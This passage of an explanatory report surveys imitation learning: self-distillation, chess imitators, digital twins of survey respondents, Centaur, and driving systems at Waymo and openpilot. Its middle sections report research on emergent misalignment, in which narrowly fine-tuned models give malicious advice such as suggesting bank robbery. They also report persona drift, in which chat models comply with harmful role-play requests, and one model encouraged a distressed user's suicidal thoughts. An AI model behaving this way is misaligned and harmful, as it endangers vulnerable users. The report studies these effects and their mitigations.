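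In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has extra information, such as a correct answer to the question. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the student writes several answers, a program checks them, and the teacher sees one of the correct ones. The paper compares this method with GRPO, the reward-training algorithm, on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives average accuracy with one attempt per question and the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts was right.

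| Model and training | One attempt | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation raised the Olmo model's score on a single attempt by seven percentage points and made no clear difference to the Qwen model's. After self-distillation, both models gained much less from repeated attempts than before, because their answers were too alike.

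Common answers become more common because the teacher gives higher probability to answers similar to the one it is shown, and it is shown common answers more often. Suppose A and B are both correct, and a model answers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. A teacher shown A gives A 95% of the time, and a teacher shown B gives B 85% of the time. The student's best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(E[ln q]), where q is the teacher's probability for that answer and E averages over the answers the teacher might be shown. For A this is 0.95^0.75 × 0.15^0.25 = 0.599, and for B it is 0.05^0.75 × 0.85^0.25 = 0.102, so A's share rises from 75% to 85.5%. The ideal policy for reward training with a KL penalty would leave the shares unchanged, because A and B receive the same reward.

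Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same effect in a task where a model had to find a path through a graph with several correct routes. The self-distilled models relied on the easy routes and failed completely on a harder test that blocked some of them. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models did not help. The result covers only teachers given a sampled correct answer. A teacher given an error message from the student's own program, for instance, may have a different effect. The mathematical analysis also assumes that the teacher stays fixed, but in the experiments it changed along with the student.

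### Playing better than the demonstrators

A narrower range of outputs can also be an advantage. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games played online. The models were pure imitators because they learned only to predict the next character of a record, with no reward. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

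The researchers varied the temperature τ, which controls how closely a model's choices follow its learned probabilities. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the model samples from the distribution it learned, and as τ approaches 0 it almost always picks the most probable option. At τ = 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above every player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its training data.

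For example, an imitator might learn equally from three players who each play well in some kinds of position and blunder in others.

| Kind of position | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Imitator at τ = 1 | Imitator near τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Good | Good | Blunder | Good 67% of the time | Good |
| Defence | Good | Blunder | Good | Good 67% of the time | Good |
| Endgame | Blunder | Good | Good | Good 67% of the time | Good |
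| A trap that none of them knows | Blunder | Blunder | Blunder | Never good | Blunder |

Each player makes a good move in two of the four kinds of position. At τ = 1, the imitator in effect picks a player at random for each move, so it also averages two out of four. Near τ = 0, it takes a majority vote and gets three right, because the vote removes the errors that only one player makes but keeps the error they share.

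Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that in their setting a perfect imitator at temperature τ = 1 cannot beat the best of its demonstrators, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lower temperatures can help even with one demonstrator, provided their mistakes are random. The chess results fit this account. Players in the 1500 group varied less in their moves than those in the weaker groups, so there was less for a lower temperature to correct. Lowering the temperature also made a large difference in only a few positions, as one would expect if it mainly removes occasional blunders.

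The claim that an imitator does only what its demonstrators do therefore holds for single moves in this example but not for whole games. The low-temperature imitator makes only moves that the players often make, but it combines them into play that none of the players could sustain. Suppose many demonstrators each choose the best action 90% of the time at each of 40 steps, and their mistakes differ. A demonstrator completes the run without a mistake 1.5% of the time, while an imitator near τ = 0 does so almost every time. The imitator's divergence from the demonstrators over the run is 4.2 nats, which is less than the smaller of the two budgets in the Mixtral experiment.

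The same voting removes rare harmful actions as well as rare blunders, but it makes an action that 51% of demonstrators would take nearly certain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that they showed only that errors were removed, and that they found no evidence that low temperatures lead to new solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

### Bad examples in one field, bad behaviour in others

Demonstrations can also change an imitator's behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither of their control datasets produced this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained flawed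 code that users had requested for educational purposes.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery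 to someone who needed money quickly.

One can see this as the problem of the dirt road with the ditch. "Give bad advice about cars" and "be someone who wants to do harm" both fit the examples, and nothing in them favours the narrower rule. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence that the models learn the broader one. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with toxic characters and grew stronger after training on wrong answers. Adding this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The control with educational requests is also consistent with this, because someone who supplies flawed code for a class need not be malicious.

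The training here is behavioural cloning, but it starts from a chat model that has usually had reward training as well. Demonstrations are not necessary for broad misalignment, since the reasoning model o3-mini also developed it when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Prior reward training does not seem necessary either. Schreiber and Goldstein included base models, which are pure imitators, and two of these, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, showed the effect, though each did so in only one of two training runs.

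Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and GPT-4o. They trained each on 5,400 examples of flawed code, then compared its completions of 240 unfinished sentences with those of a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned to write flawed code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

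Other results do not support a simple link with size. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small model, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the field of the training data. Their score, the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, ranged from 0.001 for a model with 27 billion parameters to 0.565 for one with 14 billion, with no clear relation to size. The training method reached only part of the larger model's network, which may explain its low score. The smaller model also became less capable, which may account for part of its high score.

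In the same experiments, the models trained on flawed code gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but they became more discriminatory. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between runs. But emergent misalignment differs too much between models, datasets and questions to be described by a single percentage.

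Some evidence also suggests that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and the evaluation. Wang and colleagues completely reversed the effect in a model trained on flawed code by training it further on about 200 harmless examples. They also found that real data written by people made a model broadly misaligned only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent in training. This matters for imitating people because most of the striking cases come from artificial datasets in which every answer is bad in the same way.

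### How an assistant's character drifts

A chat model's character can also change within a single conversation, without further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and while it answered in its usual character. The assistant axis is the direction from the model's average activity across the roles to its usual activity. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual character.

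The axis seems to come largely from imitation. When the researchers pushed the activity of two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as a therapist or consultant might. Later training appears to build the assistant out of helpful human characters that the base model has already learned to imitate.

Lu and colleagues measured drift by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chat models stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. This happened with all three chat models and all three simulated users.

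The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the model's previous reply. This looks more like a response to unusual input (external shift) than compounding error. The two are hard to separate, though, because what a user writes next depends on the model's previous reply.

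A conversation between a model and a copy of itself is a clearer case of self-induced shift, since the model writes both sides. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of such a conversation.

Drift makes harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. A model playing a demon also gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

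The researchers then tried to limit the drift directly by adjusting a model's internal activity to bring its position back whenever it fell below a threshold near its usual value. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around safety training, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. It also prevented harmful responses in a simulated conversation where, without the adjustment, Llama 3.3 70B had gradually come to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

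## Studies that compare imitated people with the people themselves

The experiments in the previous section scored language models against correct answers or their own usual character. To learn whether a model can stand in for a person, researchers have to record what that person does and compare it with the model's prediction. Most such studies give a chat model facts about someone in its prompt and instruct it to answer as that person would. A few train a model by behavioural cloning on large collections of human choices.

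### A thousand interviewed Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An automated interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for small sums and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

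The researchers gave a chat model information about one participant and had it predict that participant's answers. When the information included survey answers, they left out the question the model had to predict. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. The figures below come from the Claude Opus 5.5 run and cover 150 GSS questions.

Normalised accuracy is how often the model agrees with a person, divided by how often that person gives the same answers two weeks later. With the interview and the survey combined, it is 72.8/79.5, or 92%. The last column shows each method's accuracy on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and 100% is the person's own consistency.

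| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | – |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes weak methods look good, since giving everyone the same answer to each question scores 75%. The original version of the study became known for a normalised accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the figure for demographic facts alone at about 70%, so the interviews added about 15 points.

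Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" 88% of the time. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. An imitator that always says "yes" agrees with a recorded answer 88% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 112%. An imitator that reproduced the person's variability exactly would score 100%. An imitator can therefore score higher by being more consistent than the person, much as the chess models played better at a low temperature.

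Some of the success came from finding answers in the transcript. The interviews stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The chat model did no better than an ordinary statistical method, gradient-boosted decision trees, which reached 72.6% from demographics and the other survey answers. But the trees, unlike the chat model, had learned from other participants' answers to the target question. An open model fine-tuned on such answers, with interviews and surveys as input, reached 75.2%.

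The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given demographic facts missed participants' choices in the games by an average of 0.27, and those given the interview and survey missed by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when there are incentives.

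Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They state that the study's design, data collection and initial analyses were finished before the company was founded, but the revisions were not.

### New questions for the same people

A GSS question resembles the other GSS questions in the prompt. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested less familiar questions. Their group, mostly at Columbia University, built "digital twins" of people who had answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and measured 164 outcomes.

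The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
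|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, chat model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins and those given only demographic facts did not differ significantly in accuracy, in the statistical sense. The full twins' predictions did correlate better with people's answers, so the extra information helped to rank people without bringing the predictions closer to what each person said. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 put them in the right order, but each is off by 1, just as it would be if the prediction were 3 for both.

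An earlier test of the same kind of twins, on questions held out from the original questionnaire, gave a normalised accuracy of 88%. That test had no demographic baseline, so it could not show how much of the 88% came from knowing the individual. Normalised accuracy means little unless researchers also report the score of a prediction made with no personal information.

Park and colleagues repeated two of the Columbia checks, and their results seem to conflict with those of Peng and colleagues. Simulations based on demographic facts agreed more with a generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%), but those based on the interview and survey agreed more with the real person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Better models may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and found no setting with a correlation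 above 0.232. A more likely explanation is that their questions were more novel. Predicting one social attitude from many others in the same survey is easier than predicting a reaction to a hiring algorithm from a personality test.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where the people made mistakes. In a classic experiment on people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, the twins showed a strong effect, but they showed none in a new experiment on the same tendency. The chat model was probably trained on descriptions of the classic experiment, so its human-like behaviour there is weak evidence that it would behave like a person elsewhere.

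Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. The choice of demonstrator therefore matters, because the same method can imitate one person noticeably better than another.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name to predict human choices in psychology experiments. They converted 160 experiments, containing 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, into text and named the collection Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on it. Only the words that recorded a person's choice counted towards the loss, so the training was behavioural cloning with log loss. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation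 model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The researchers trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%. The average log loss was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists designed for the individual tasks. These losses mean that Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability (geometric mean) of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama.

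This first test involves new people but familiar tasks. Binz and colleagues therefore also changed the tasks.

| Change from the training data | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision problem, with flying carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to explore in place of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

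Centaur had the lowest log loss in every row. The logic questions came from an American law school admission test that offers five answers to each question, and giving each answer an equal probability results in a log loss of 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur's predictions for these questions were better than Llama's but no better than chance.

All of these scores come from open-loop tests, in which the model sees a participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. Musslick (2025) stresses that a model can do well on these tests and still fail to produce plausible behaviour on its own.

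Binz and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. (They call these tests "open-loop", the reverse of the usage here.) In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. In the spaceship task, people range from those who only repeat what was rewarded to those who plan ahead by reasoning about how the task works, and Centaur's runs showed a similar range. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that this task has no objectively correct answers, so people and Centaur have to be compared by their distributions of strategies. These results are better evidence of imitation than the log losses, but the training data included both kinds of task.

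### What Centaur relies on

Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, if people choose between two keys and repeat their previous choice 80% of the time, a rule based only on this tendency has a log loss of 0.50, which is lower than the cognitive models' average. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur did better than the cognitive models even when they removed the task altogether, but did worse in some other tasks when they removed the earlier choices. The driving imitators that relied on the previous action had a similar fault.

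Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's input in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, kept only the sequence of keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J.

Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and in two of them when it was given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. However, it did significantly better with the original input than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the context.

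The instruction to output J is the least convincing of the three tests. The text after it still described a person pressing various keys and receiving points, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction, which the person was evidently not following. The test with only the keys is more convincing because it shows that a model can beat the cognitive models in some tasks without any information about what the person was doing. Beating those models is therefore weak evidence that Centaur represents how people think about a task.

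Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about this critique before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person could produce. According to the news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. In the same story, Binz describes a more modest use for the model, which is to try out experiments before running them on people.

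*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism. Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour could accept this for familiar tasks. It becomes a practical problem in a new situation, because the recordings are no longer enough to determine what the person would do and there is no known mechanism to predict it from.

Two independent studies tested Centaur further from its training data. Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on it and got worse results than with GPT-4.1, although they thought the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the format of their questions might be responsible. The other test was part of a benchmark for predicting groups' answers.

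### Predicting groups

Predicting what share of a population will choose each answer is easier than predicting who will choose it, because individual errors can cancel out. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets from more than 130 countries and tested 45 language models on them. The tasks included opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests.

The score compares the model's prediction with the assumption that every answer is equally popular. It measures how far each is from people's real answers by total variation distance (TV):

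S = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares)].

Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no. The equal split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% and 38% is off by 8, so it scores 60. (In practice the researchers divided by the average distance over each whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better, so current models may score higher. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference. The models did best on opinion surveys and worse when people had to choose what to do, such as in gambles or moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness or belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than the equal split. Training chat models to be helpful and honest may make it harder for them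 to imitate unhelpful and dishonest people.

Centaur scored 8.54 on the benchmark, and the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model scored 16.56. Both improved on the base model. Training on ten million choices from laboratory tasks therefore helped less with this wider range of questions than general training in following instructions did.

Predictions were also less accurate when Hu and colleagues asked about a particular group instead of the whole population. The score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 5.0 for those defined by political views, but by only 1.2 for men or women. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on a typical question.

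*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and Lee, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) uses a game that shows why choices can be harder to predict than opinions. Two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other also receives a 20-dollar bonus. Someone who expects a request for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the requests show how many steps ahead people reason. Nearly all the advanced methods the researchers tried, across many models, failed to reproduce the distribution of human requests.

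*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (late 2026) tests a small specialised model, which can run on a laptop, on familiar and new kinds of survey question. On held-out questions from surveys of a kind the model had trained on, its predictions for population groups were off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 for using the national figure for every group. On new questions, the specialised model was off by 4.7 points, while the general models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, were off by 3.7 and 3.3. Much of the accuracy in such tests comes from knowing the national figure, and the specialised training gave no advantage over the general models on new questions.

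In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found a sharper drop. Their simulated respondents came within about two percentage points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting intentions for Congress, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The model's training data may include many polls on the prominent questions, so its accuracy there could come from recall. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result.

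### Predicting the results of experiments

Models have done better at predicting which experimental treatments will have the larger effects. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated respondents who saw the different versions of each experiment, and the researchers compared the simulated differences with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results does not explain it. In 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower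 but comparable to those of expert forecasters.

The predicted effects were systematically too large. A correlation does not show this, because predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulations based on demographic facts overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and surveys by 4.9. In one experiment, the real participants showed no significant effect, but the demographic simulations produced a positive effect and the survey simulations a negative one.

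Further training on human data can improve predictions for unfamiliar studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and report better predictions of the distribution of responses in studies outside the training data. Variety in the training data may matter, since these experiments were much more similar to the test studies than Centaur's laboratory tasks were to SimBench.

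### Too little variety

Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the survey part of Park and colleagues' study, simulations given demographic facts had 70% of the real standard deviation, and those given the interview and survey had 87%. Simulated attitudes were also more strongly correlated with political ideology than real ones. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the simulations given the most information. Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, likewise says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

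Some of this loss follows from trying to be right about each individual. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would answer yes to a question and 40 would answer no, and nothing known about them indicates which answer each would give. An imitator that answers yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but shows no variety. One that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Designers therefore have to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistic sample of what people do. Better information about each person reduces this conflict, which is consistent with the improvement from 70% to 87%.

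Reward training seems to remove more variety. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, the tuned version scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base model was better on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reverse KL divergence used in reward training, which favours concentrating on one well-rewarded answer.

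Simulated answers that vary too little also inflate effects measured in standard deviations, but only slightly. If their spread is 70% of the real spread, a correctly predicted difference between two groups looks 1.4 times as large as it should. Most of an 8.2-fold inflation must have another cause, probably that simulated people react too strongly, or too uniformly, to the difference between the two versions of an experiment.

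### Rare decisions and inconsistent people

All of these studies use surveys, games or laboratory choices with little at stake. In Park and colleagues' economic games, participants could earn a bonus of at most ten dollars, and even at those stakes the simulations predicted their choices no better than the sample average did. Answers to moral dilemmas in a questionnaire have no consequences. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the decisions someone might want an imitated overseer to make, such as whether to shut down a system that may be dangerous. Few people have made such a decision, so there are hardly any recordings to train on or compare with.

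People's inconsistency also makes errors harder to detect. Suppose a perfect imitator of Park and colleagues' participants would match 79.5% of their recorded answers, the same share the participants matched themselves, and a faulty imitator matches 78.5%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 12,800 independent comparisons. If people always gave the same answer, about 160 comparisons would give the same chance of detecting an imitator that got one answer in a hundred wrong.

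Averaging over many people and questions can supply that many comparisons, but the average cannot show whether the imitation fails on trivial questions or on important ones. For a single serious decision, even the person's own consistency is hard to measure. Asking again two weeks later would mostly test whether the person remembers the first answer, and the person might answer a hypothetical version of the question differently from how they would choose in reality.

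## Imitation-trained systems in everyday use

Systems in daily use meet situations that nobody chose in advance, so their service records can reveal failures that laboratory tests missed. But the records are hard to interpret because few of these systems learn only by imitation. Most companies combine imitation with reward training, hand-written rules and human help, and an outsider usually cannot tell which part caused or prevented a failure.

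### Training on human driving

The driver-assistance software openpilot, made by comma.ai, is one of the closest things to a pure imitator on public roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains its driving policy on real driving data inside a simulator, with the policy in control.

The company's first simulators used geometry to change the viewpoint of recorded images, much as Pomerleau did for ALVINN. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, these simulators could simulate only small changes of speed, and policies trained in them did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. The policies also learned to exploit visual flaws in the simulation. The 2026 version replaces the geometry with a learned simulator.

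1. A large network trains on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, nearly five years' worth. It learns to predict the next camera frame from the previous frames and the car's action, and also to predict future actions.
2. A recent version of the driving policy drives inside this simulator for a few seconds while software adds disturbances, such as a lag in the steering.
3. The simulator suggests what the car should do at each point. It also receives frames from slightly later in the real recording, which give it a place to steer back to.
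4. The policy trains to predict the suggested actions.

This method is close to DAgger, except that a network supplies the labels instead of the demonstrator. The policy practises recovering from its own errors without a person labelling them, but the labels are only as good as the simulator's model of human driving. According to the release notes, users of the test version now prefer the network to openpilot's adaptive cruise control for controlling the car's speed. This preference is evidence more of comfort than of safety, since a person is still in the driver's seat.

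Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, depend less on human demonstrations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company once relied heavily on recordings of people driving but now has far more driverless mileage than recorded human driving. Software called the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the new policy in simulation before releasing it. It also trains the policy with rewards in the simulator.

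The simulation has to be closed-loop because the other cars in a replayed recording do not react if the robotaxi brakes or swerves (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). In one example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, then continues with generated camera and lidar images (Waymo, 2026). On the road, a separate program checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

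Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems of this kind. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and that the company's experience does not settle the debate.

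### How often driverless cars need help

When a driverless car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a human remote assistance agent, who answers or suggests a path. The number of such requests would help measure how often the software reaches the limits of its training. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this number and for the share of requests in which the human's answer changed the car's plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven refused to say how often their staff step in. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states only that the frequency varies.

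Waymo told the senator in its letter that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles that drives over 4 million miles a week, and that an exchange typically lasts seconds. These figures are compatible with almost any rate of requests. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer one request for every 2.8 miles driven. If they were idle most of the time, the rate could be a hundred times lower.

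A raw count of requests would also be ambiguous. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when they could proceed confidently, and the company writes that the software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Senator Markey's second figure, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, would have avoided much of this problem.

California publishes how often test drivers take over from the software. Citing these data, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reports that cars from the company Nuro averaged 646 miles per takeover in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. The software may have got worse, but testing on harder roads or telling drivers to take over earlier would also lower the average. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a safer system either. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions can make a robot cheaper to run, but withholding help that it needs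 can make it less safe.

According to *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), the public versions of operators' quarterly reports on commercial service to California's Public Utilities Commission are "highly redacted" because the operators claim confidentiality.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests rose so sharply that agents fell behind, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other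 drivers to swerve around them.

In a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) gave unusually detailed figures:

- 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.
- The first signals failed around noon, but requests did not markedly exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.
- The vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the commission's rules count as needing outside help, or about two per vehicle.
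- More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest.

Waymo cautions that heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, and that nobody can always be certain whether the car needed the help it received. The 96% therefore does not measure how often human help solved the problem.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 25 arrive, then after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits seven and a half minutes. The theorems about queries do not cover this problem, because they count the questions that a single imitator asks over time, whereas a power cut puts hundreds of copies of the same software in an unfamiliar situation at once.

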